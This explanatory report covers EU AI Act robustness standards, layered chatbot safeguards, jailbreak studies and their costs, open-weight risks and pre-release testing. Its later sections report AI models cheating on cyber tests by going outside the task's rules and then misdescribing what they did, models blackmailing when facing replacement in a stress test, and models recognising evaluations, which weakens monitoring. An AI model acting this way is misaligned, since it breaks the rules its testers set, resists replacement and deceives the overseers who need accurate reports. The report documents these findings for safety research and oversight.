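# Generative AI safety measures, technical progress and the standards meant to connect them to the law

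## How a legal duty becomes a technical requirement

Generative AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The companies that build them add safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that make misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful. Governments have begun to make some safeguards compulsory, most broadly in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. These laws mostly require a result and leave the method open. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market, then has to work out what the required result means for its own product and how to prove that it has achieved it. Technical standards, which recognised bodies publish, are meant to help by setting out requirements or test methods in enough detail for others to check. For generative AI, many of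 those standards do not exist yet, and for some legal duties nobody knows a method that a standard could describe.

A generative model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer runs a huge body of text or images through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that material well. What the model has learned is spread across the parameters, so there is no file of facts that someone could open and edit.

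Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on chosen examples. Developers use it to make a model helpful, or to make it refuse certain requests. The refusal is a learned tendency, so unusual wording can sometimes get round it. Partly for that reason, developers also add filters. These are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check the user's messages and the model's replies and block some of them.

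An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. It produces a finding about the cases the testers tried. It does not determine whether that finding is good enough, which is often a legal question.

### From the statute to the test

The duty to be robust shows each step from law to technical requirement. Loosely, a system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its builders expected. *Article 15* of the Act (European Commission online edition) imposes this duty on high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance in hiring, schooling or policing. They must reach "an appropriate level" of robustness and be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments,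 adopted this wording without a metric or figure. Article 15 requires providers to declare levels of accuracy in the instructions for use, but not levels of robustness. Its second paragraph directs the Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, read this as an acknowledgement that such methods are still lacking.

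The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products other EU safety law already covers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

Official guidance, from the Commission or from national authorities, sits below the statute. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to robustness with six steps: set the goals and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide, repeating the process if the system falls short. One worked example is a system that detects false reports, where a stray keyword could cause a true complaint to be labelled false and never followed up. To test for this, the provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, changes 5% of the words at random, and compares the system's answers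 on the altered and original complaints. In another example, about a system that helps to decide promotions, the provider's own design team sets the thresholds. The guide has no legal force, and AESIA offers it as a stopgap until European standards arrive.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standard through a joint committee, JTC 21, which includes experts from industry, academia and wider society. The European Commission says in its published answers on standardisation that it requests the standards, sends officials to the meetings as observers who do not draft, and reviews the finished text. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. There is no finished robustness standard to cite. In December 2025 AESIA pointed to a draft on accuracy and robustness numbered prEN 18229-2. By July 2026 a Luxembourg government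 data sheet, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), gave that number to a draft on transparency and listed no major draft devoted to robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate part on robustness. The robustness standard is one of several European standards that are running late.

Even a finished standard may specify less than a newcomer would expect. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) doubts that any standard could list every robustness technique or prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It instead wants standards to give providers criteria for choosing measures and to state clearly the conditions under which testing must take place.

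Test methods, many of them written by international committees, are more specific still. The two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly circulated a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). But a general method leaves choices to be made for each product. Tamponi and colleagues name two: robustness *of what*, and robustness *to what*. A video filter for children should above all let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some innocent videos, whereas a shop may tolerate false alarms from a system that catches most shoplifters, so the two need different measures of performance. The disturbances also differ between products. A system that reads medical scans has to cope with a change of scanner, and a text classifier with typing errors.

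Someone must then choose the acceptance threshold, the measured value at which a test counts as passed. If the Spanish complaint sorter changes its answer on three of every hundred altered complaints, Article 15 does not settle whether it is robust. According to the JRC brief, standards are expected to help providers define robustness metrics without fixing a measure for every system. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) similarly forecasts that standards on accuracy will probably support sound procedure but leave the decisive choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the law. This is partly because how many genuine complaints a police force may lose is not purely an engineering question, and the tolerable number of errors is surely lower for a system that guides surgery. The related European draft on cybersecurity is more ambitious. According to its project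 page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately meets a given security goal.

The last layer is conformity assessment, the procedure that checks a product against its requirements before it goes on sale. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes a range of routes, from internal control, where the provider checks itself, to full quality assurance with an outside body. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Whoever does the checking depends on the layers above, as shown by the list of evidence in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. Some items need only a yes or no, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. Others call for judgement, such as whether the testing was thorough and covered all relevant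 scenarios. Without a standard that defines "thorough", assessors have to apply their own criteria.

### Why the law stops at outcomes

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Sebastian Hallensleben, writing as chair of JTC 21, gives the usual reasons in *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025). Lawmakers often lack specialist knowledge and need years to negotiate a complex law, while standards committees are full of specialists and can often work somewhat faster. Legal requirements also have to be broad, since the same sentence of Article 15 covers a shoplifting detector and a medical scanner, and no single number would suit both.

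The arrangement sacrifices some legitimacy. Hallensleben concedes that standardisation is not democratic. It relies on near-unanimity among the participants and a duty to include everyone affected, but large companies can pay full-time experts while academics and civil society groups struggle to fund their travel. In its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to monitor the work in detail. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request for more openness made on 27 November 2026.

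For generative AI, the argument from speed is also weaker than it looks. Hallensleben observes that standards committees usually take up a new field only after research and development have settled down, which had not happened by January 2025. Legislators can adopt a statute while the technology is still changing, but a committee cannot agree on methods that have yet to be developed.

The law allows for changing technology through the term "state of the art", which means the best generally acknowledged practice at a given time and helps to set how much an authority can demand. Article 8 of the Act applies it to all the high-risk requirements. A provider need not achieve what nobody knows how to do, but cannot rely on outdated methods. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* tries to make the idea usable by framing tests for when a safeguard counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art.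 It can still be hard to tell whether a practice is generally acknowledged. The JRC brief notes that many techniques now pass from laboratory to product in a very short time, and that existing international standards do not address many generative systems. If a few companies each rely on their own unpublished method, it is far from clear that the field has acknowledged any of them.

### What a provider has to prove

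A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the Official Journal. Following one is optional, but it earns a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities take the product to comply unless they can show otherwise. *Article 40* of the Act grants this presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". That limit matters now because the only harmonised standard for the Act so far, which the Commission cited in October 2026, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's subject as the management system of organisations that provide AI. A company could follow the standard fully and still gain no presumption that its product is robust.

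Where no standard exists, the provider has the same duty but must make the whole case for compliance alone. It must decide what "appropriate" means for its product, choose the disturbances, the metric and the threshold, run the tests, and document why the result suffices. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators and companies learn under the Act, points out that this work takes legal, technical and domain expertise, and that the lawyers and engineers often work separately. If every company improvises, the results will also be hard to compare across companies and countries.

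*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) shows that an improvised case has little legal effect. The paper assesses a system that recognises emotions in faces, using a published assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. This produced a structured evaluation, but it did not establish a presumption of conformity or count as the conformity assessment that the Act requires. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, would not have done so either, because it covers the organisation rather than the individual product.

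Under *Article 41*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission may write its own requirements, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, neglect fundamental rights or depart from what the Commission asked for. It may do so only if it has cited no standard on the point and expects to cite none within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as standards, but they are stricter on providers that take another route, who must justify their solutions as at least equivalent.

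Several other kinds of document circulate alongside these, and people easily confuse their legal weight.

| Document | Who writes it | What a provider gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers |
| Code of practice | Experts and interested parties, in a process that the Commission organises | One accepted way to show compliance, without the presumption |
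| Official guidelines | The Commission or a national authority | Knowledge of how an authority reads the law |
| Voluntary framework | Any government, association or company | No legal effect under the Act, though it may yield useful evidence |

The Commission presents its code for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, as comparable to a harmonised standard. However, according to the Parliament's briefing, only the standard brings a presumption of conformity. The law firm Paul Weiss reports in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission issued draft guidelines in 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. Singapore's governance framework for generative AI is voluntary.

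### Three gaps and four questions

Complaints that regulation lags behind AI conflate at least three problems. The safeguard gap is the distance between what a model can do and what the available safeguards can prevent. For example, a chatbot can explain how to make a poison, and its filters miss the request when a user splits it into innocent-looking pieces. The standards gap is the distance between methods that work in practice and an agreed written standard that describes them. Engineers already test text classifiers by swapping words, but no harmonised standard specifies how many swaps to make or what result is acceptable. The feasibility gap is the distance between what a law requires and what any known method can deliver or demonstrate. A law requiring proof that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer would create such a gap, because testers can try only a sample of the possible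 requests.

Progress on one of these gaps can leave the others unchanged. If JTC 21 adopted the Spanish word-changing test with a pass mark, part of the standards gap would close, but this would not hinder an attacker who chooses the words deliberately. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish natural disturbances, such as noise, from adversarial ones, which someone constructs to cause an error, and random changes do not test for the adversarial kind. A better filter narrows the safeguard gap as soon as a company installs it, whether or not any committee has described it. A parliament can close a feasibility gap by requiring less, without making any system safer.

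Nobody has defined adequate governance of AI, so nobody can measure how far the world falls short of it or whether that gap is widening. The usual indices count laws, strategies and institutions, but a higher count is not evidence that harm has fallen. In banking, the Basel accords turned the goal of safe banks into minimum capital ratios that an auditor can check, and AI has no equivalent. This is a fair objection to sweeping claims about regulation as a whole. It also applies to Article 15, which does not define "an appropriate level".

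The objection is much weaker against a claim about one duty at one time, because the questions are then narrow enough to answer: what the law required, what was feasible with the methods of the day, what anyone could measure, and which document was meant to connect the three. Feasibility and measurement need separate answers because a developer may have a safeguard that works but no accepted way to show that it does.

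## Safeguards against dangerous misuse of chatbots

A chatbot that can help a student plan a virology experiment can also help someone use a virus to do harm. The companies behind the most capable models therefore use several safeguards to keep users from getting help with biological, chemical and computer attacks. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers layer them in the hope that one will block a request that another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

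### The layers and what each one misses

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts safeguards by where they act. Some change the model's parameters, others are in the software around the model, and others are outside AI, such as security in supply chains.

Refusal training, a form of fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Some developers also teach the model to reason about its rules before it answers. Refusing takes hardly any extra computing. Reasoning takes more, but it seems to help. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) notes that models set to reason for longer are generally harder to trick.

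A model's learned tendency to refuse can be weaker than its developer believes. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found an example shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its outer biology filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although an earlier OpenAI model had refused them under the same condition. Variants with the full set of safeguards refused every time, so the filters would have hidden the weakness from ordinary users. OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant that refused every request in the test.

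Those filters are classifiers, models that label a message as dangerous or harmless. Some analyze not only messages and replies but also the chatbot's hidden reasoning or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while composing an answer. Timm and colleagues warn that disguised or indirect phrasing often gets past filters that read only text. They consider monitors on activations harder to evade in many cases, though developers have to calibrate them. A text classifier must run on every message, even though nearly all are harmless, so the computation it needs grows with traffic. A simple monitor on activations should need much less computation, since it reuses numbers the chatbot has already produced.

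Safeguards can also block honest users. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark consists of 542 biology prompts in three tiers: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; risky topics that verified researchers should be able to pursue; and harmless topics, some of which border on risky ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026, which still left more than four in ten unanswered. Most people never ask about such borderline topics and would meet far fewer refusals, but a working biologist might be refused often.

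A refusal rate alone is a poor measure. A model that refused everything would get the top score, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out. The firm's Safety Index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless requests of the same type, and gives the refusals more weight.

Companies use account monitoring to find patterns across a user's history, such as repeated attempts to get round a refusal, and can then ban the account. However, a user may succeed before anyone notices, and a banned user can return under another name or go to a competitor.

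Restricted access reserves the riskier abilities for people whose identity the company has checked. BioTIER's middle tier depends on these checks, because without them a developer must either refuse that tier's topics to everyone or open them to everyone. For biological design tools, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of identity checks inspired by the rules against money laundering. They argue that filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. However, identity checks shut out honest people without credentials and do not stop a vetted insider from misusing the tools.

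Outsiders know little about how well monitoring and access controls work in practice. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that current evaluations focus on the model and leave much outside it unexamined.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began evaluating leading models in November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of results from more than 30 systems. The figures are now dated, but they show the growth of capabilities and safeguards side by side.

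Models' cyber and biology capabilities have grown quickly. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and two years later the best completed half. The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled roughly every eight months. Growth has since sped up, and in May 2026 UK AISI put the doubling time on its narrow cyber tests at a few months. In biology, models overtook researchers with doctorates on AISI's open-ended questions in 2024. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet.

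AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. A universal jailbreak is one method that makes a model answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Bypassing chatbot safeguards came to require more effort. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that made one leading system answer requests about biological misuse. For another system, released six months later, an expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Meanwhile, several companies had added layers of safeguards, including real-time classifiers, and had put more work into finding and fixing jailbreaks.

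The 40-fold rise compares two systems in biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains, so it should not be read as an industry trend. The attacker got past the safeguards in both cases. The seven hours is how long an expert took, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison also doesn't measure whether a novice could have used the answers.

UK AISI saw much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were hardly more robust, with differences in capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

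### The price of breaking four models

AISI did not name the two systems, but FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, named the models it tested when it launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. For the launch, Timm and colleagues attacked four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The team gathered 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program selected 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500. They applied the attacks to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

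Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

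Software graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels on 89% of the 600 answers the team checked. It missed nearly a quarter of the real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the counts below are more likely too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search | Estimated cost of a first jailbreak in the cheapest domain |
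|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

Of the two dollar columns, the average is what the team spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The estimate is the cost to an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and stops at the first success. It multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of candidates the attacker tries and the number of attempts per candidate, with a correction for near-duplicates.

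No attack on Claude or GPT succeeded, so the team used a statistical rule to estimate the cost of finding one that would. If none of *N* attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a search would cost roughly $14,200. A larger test with no successes would have produced a higher figure, so the estimate partly reflects the size of the test.

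In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain. This seems inconsistent with the technical report, in which Timm and colleagues record no universal biology jailbreak for that model.

The clean results for Claude and GPT need a larger qualification, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the target's responses. They left adaptive attacks for later because of the expense, but acknowledged that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026 UK AISI had announced an adaptive technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Claude and GPT resisted the common attacks, but nothing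 in the leaderboard suggests that they would have resisted AISI, which had found a way into every system it tested.

Developers have since released newer models. Gray Swan, a company that pays people to attack models in public competitions, publishes the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance at 2.9% for biological misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because Gray Swan also counts breaks that are not universal. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 24 tries on the OpenAI model and 11 on Google's. Real attempts are not independent, and one purpose of account monitoring is to stop attackers before they can make that many.

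### Why the defence trails

A defender has to close every opening because an attacker needs only one. FAR.AI's 67 techniques alone yield more than a hundred million valid combinations, and no developer can try more than a small fraction of them. The expert-chosen attacks succeeded far more often than the random ones, but mostly in the same places. Developers can therefore at least use a random search, which takes few resources, to find where to look.

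Each new ability also needs its own threat model, which describes who might misuse it, how, and what help they would need. Writing one takes specialists, who do not always agree. When FAR.AI had pairs of experts review its technical requests, they disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about biology, because the same procedure may be used in industry or to make a bomb. Someone has to decide which requests are acceptable before anyone can train a classifier to enforce that decision.

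A safeguard built for one threat may not protect against others. Timm and colleagues used the expert-chosen attacks to find ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Its successor, Grok 4.5, blocked all ten, but it was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so, in the other four domains.

Safeguards also cost money for staff and computing, and they annoy paying customers, while most of the harm from a misused chatbot would fall on people who never bought it. A company that invests heavily in safeguards may therefore gain little over a rival that does not. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed that July. An attacker blocked by those companies can try a competitor's model. If several models are capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the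 public's protection depends on the one with the weakest safeguards.

### A floor built from existing defences

FAR.AI's response is its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Despite the name, it is not a technical standard of the kind that JTC 21 writes, since FAR.AI drew it up alone and no recognised body has agreed to it. It requires developers to deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that achieve a particular result:

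- The safeguards must cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.
- They must withstand the catalogue of 67 techniques, including combinations that an attacker already knows or could readily discover.
- No such attack may reliably obtain usable help with a harmful task.

The developer chooses how to get there. Timm and colleagues recommend five measures, drawn from defences that leading companies already run and from their own experience of attacking models:

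- monitor the model's reasoning as well as its answers;
- monitor its activations for signs of a dangerous answer in the making;
- put independent filters on inputs and outputs, and have them consider the whole conversation;
- train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's;
- test combinations of attacks as well as single ones.

Meeting this floor is already feasible for models that run on the developer's own computers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and so did the flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered just before them. FAR.AI suggests that governments could write the floor into their purchasing rules or use it to decide which models to test most closely. The floor could also help settle what counts as state of the art under laws that require robust safeguards, as the EU's does for the most advanced models.

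It is less clear whether the Minimal Standard can keep pace. Its requirements rise only after a leading developer has deployed a better defence and described it publicly, so they will always lag behind the leaders. In a new domain where nobody has a working defence, there is nothing to base a requirement on. The standard currently omits adaptive attacks, which a skilled adversary would be most likely to use against a model that passes. FAR.AI plans to cover them in a later version and promises regular revisions.

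The Minimal Standard's wording also leaves room for weak safeguards. The leaderboard would not count a jailbreak as universal if it worked on 70% of the chemical requests, even though that would be more than enough to help a poisoner. The standard does not limit refusals of harmless requests either, so a developer could satisfy it with a chatbot that refuses to discuss most of biology.

Other proposals would fill some of these gaps. GovAI wants developers to report wrong refusals on shared benchmarks, and to specify how their safeguards will strengthen as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse. It also wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model's safeguards may differ between platforms. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum proposal to rate the severity of jailbreaks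 by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Such a scale could replace the single cut-off at 75%.

A minimum standard that lags by some months would still be worth having, because the attacks it covers take the least effort and far more people can carry them out than can devise a new one.

### Models that anyone can download

FAR.AI tested only models that run on their developers' computers. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers, and there is no account to ban. The effects of refusal training remain in the weights, but UK AISI warned in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* in August 2025 that a few minutes of further fine-tuning could undo even training meant to resist such tampering.

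A developer cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that other people already hold. FAR.AI made this point in *Security Stress Test* in May 2026, after the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, had failed almost completely. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of that model to draft harmful requests for its leaderboard. It also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because proprietary models often refused.

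SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models. The most cautious refused almost all the dangerous prompts, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Open-weight models are also close behind closed models in ability. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. AISI's trends report describes their benefit as an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious users being able to exploit it, which governments and companies can use to prepare. In cybersecurity, this buffer may last only about half a year.

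Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can estimate how dangerous others could make the model. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This result was reassuring because gpt-oss's abilities were limited, so the reassurance would not extend to a stronger model.

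The most promising safeguard for open-weight models is to remove documents on dangerous topics from the data before training. The model then never learns the material, so an attacker cannot recover it by removing the model's refusals. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed material on weapons of mass destruction and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a baseline of random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities, but much of the harmful capability remained.

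In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), UK AISI and its academic partners found that language models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. AISI described filtering as potentially more than ten times as effective against such tampering as defences added after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so filtering may offer less protection when a chatbot has internet access.

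In October 2026 UK AISI published a more mixed finding about open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. Filtering their training data was effective and selective, but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* offers a likely reason. If the missing data are public, anyone who has the weights can train the model on them, and AI systems can now help with that work. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them. The protein result does not overturn the one for chatbots, which learn from very different data, but it gives developers good reason to attack their own filtered models before publishing the weights, since published weights cannot be recalled.

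## Safety tests before a model's release

A new model may reach millions of users within days of its launch. The leading companies therefore test their models before release, partly to decide which safeguards the models need. Some also give early access to outside testers such as UK AISI. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but many of the dangers that worry testers most have no agreed protocol yet.

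### How a score becomes a risk rating

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) catalogues the elements of existing evaluations, though any one evaluation may lack some of them. A test for a dangerous ability generally starts from a threat model, such as a small criminal group using a chatbot to break into a hospital's network. The testers then choose tasks as proxies for the skills the group would need. In the cyber tests described in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model has to find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment. This might require exploiting a security weakness or working out what a compiled program does. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack.

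Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. A model that fails at first may succeed with clearer instructions, better software tools, more computing time or more attempts. It may also refuse a task it can complete. Testers therefore often use a version with fewer safeguards, or fine-tune the model for the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If they try less hard than a determined attacker would, they will underestimate the danger.

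A program can easily score a hacking test whose answer is a flag, a hidden string of text that the model must find. Scoring a plan for a laboratory experiment takes an expert, or another AI model whose scores the testers have compared with experts' scores.

The last step, inferring the risk from the score, depends most on judgement. Suppose a model finds 60 flags out of 100. To conclude that the hospital is in danger, the testers also have to argue that the tasks resemble real break-ins, that the hospital's staff would not notice the attack in time, and that criminals could get as much out of the model as the testers did.

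Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Testers put the model in situations where it could deceive someone or break a rule, and record how often it does.

### Why it is harder to show that a danger is absent

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. For example, a model that breaks into a realistic test network without help is capable of doing so, even if its other attempts fail. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but the testers may also have failed to draw it out or chosen unrepresentative tasks, or the model may have held back.

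Testers can also miss jailbreaks that rarely work, because they make a limited number of attempts. By the rule that FAR.AI applied to its failed jailbreaks, 300 failed attempts in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 1%, and the users of a popular model will make far more than 300 attempts. The rule also covers only the kinds of attempts the testers made, so someone with a new approach might succeed much more often.

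The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Acting without proof of the danger was sensible, but it meant that the public's safety then depended on the added safeguards rather than on the tests.

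A test that finds bad conduct may reveal little about how common it is. In one Anthropic experiment, models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, but the experiment was not designed to estimate how often they would do so. Lynch, one of the researchers, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, though the model could always accept being replaced. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, emphasized that the experiment was a stress test and did not represent normal use.

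### Cheating on cyber tests

In July 2026 UK AISI published a study of how often models break the rules of its cyber tests. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and marked any attempt to cheat.

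All five models covered in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) attempted to cheat. Over 475 runs per model, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, chance alone could move each rate by two or three percentage points either way. The order of the three OpenAI models therefore means little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real.

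Common attempts included searching the internet for a solution, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some attempts. It also revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which would inflate the rates.

Asking the models afterwards did not work well as a check, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been a misunderstanding of the rules, and AISI does not use "cheating" to imply an intent to deceive. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often did not mention the forbidden action.

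These were attempts to cheat, and the study's importance depends mostly on whether any succeeded unnoticed. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and they know of no case where undetected cheating inflated a score. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI. The rates of attempted cheating may not carry over to other kinds of work, because the model's instructions in these tasks are to hack one system and leave another alone, and few ordinary jobs require such a fine distinction.

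More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than capability. This is mildly encouraging, since developers can change how they train models. However, a more capable model that cheats at the same rate may do so in ways that are harder to detect.

American testers have faced the same problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Such checks take time, but some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies now give them far less time with a model before its release, and that the cost of the computing they need has soared.

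### Models that suspect a test

A tester who misses a model's cheating will tend to overestimate its dangerous abilities. A model's ability to recognise an alignment evaluation is called "evaluation awareness". It may lead testers to underestimate the danger, which is more worrying, because the model could behave well only while it believes it is being tested.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The result comes from a wider programme of testing before release, in which AISI tracks how easily a monitor could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, and its monitor is typically another AI model that reads its actions and written reasoning.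 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than the team expected.

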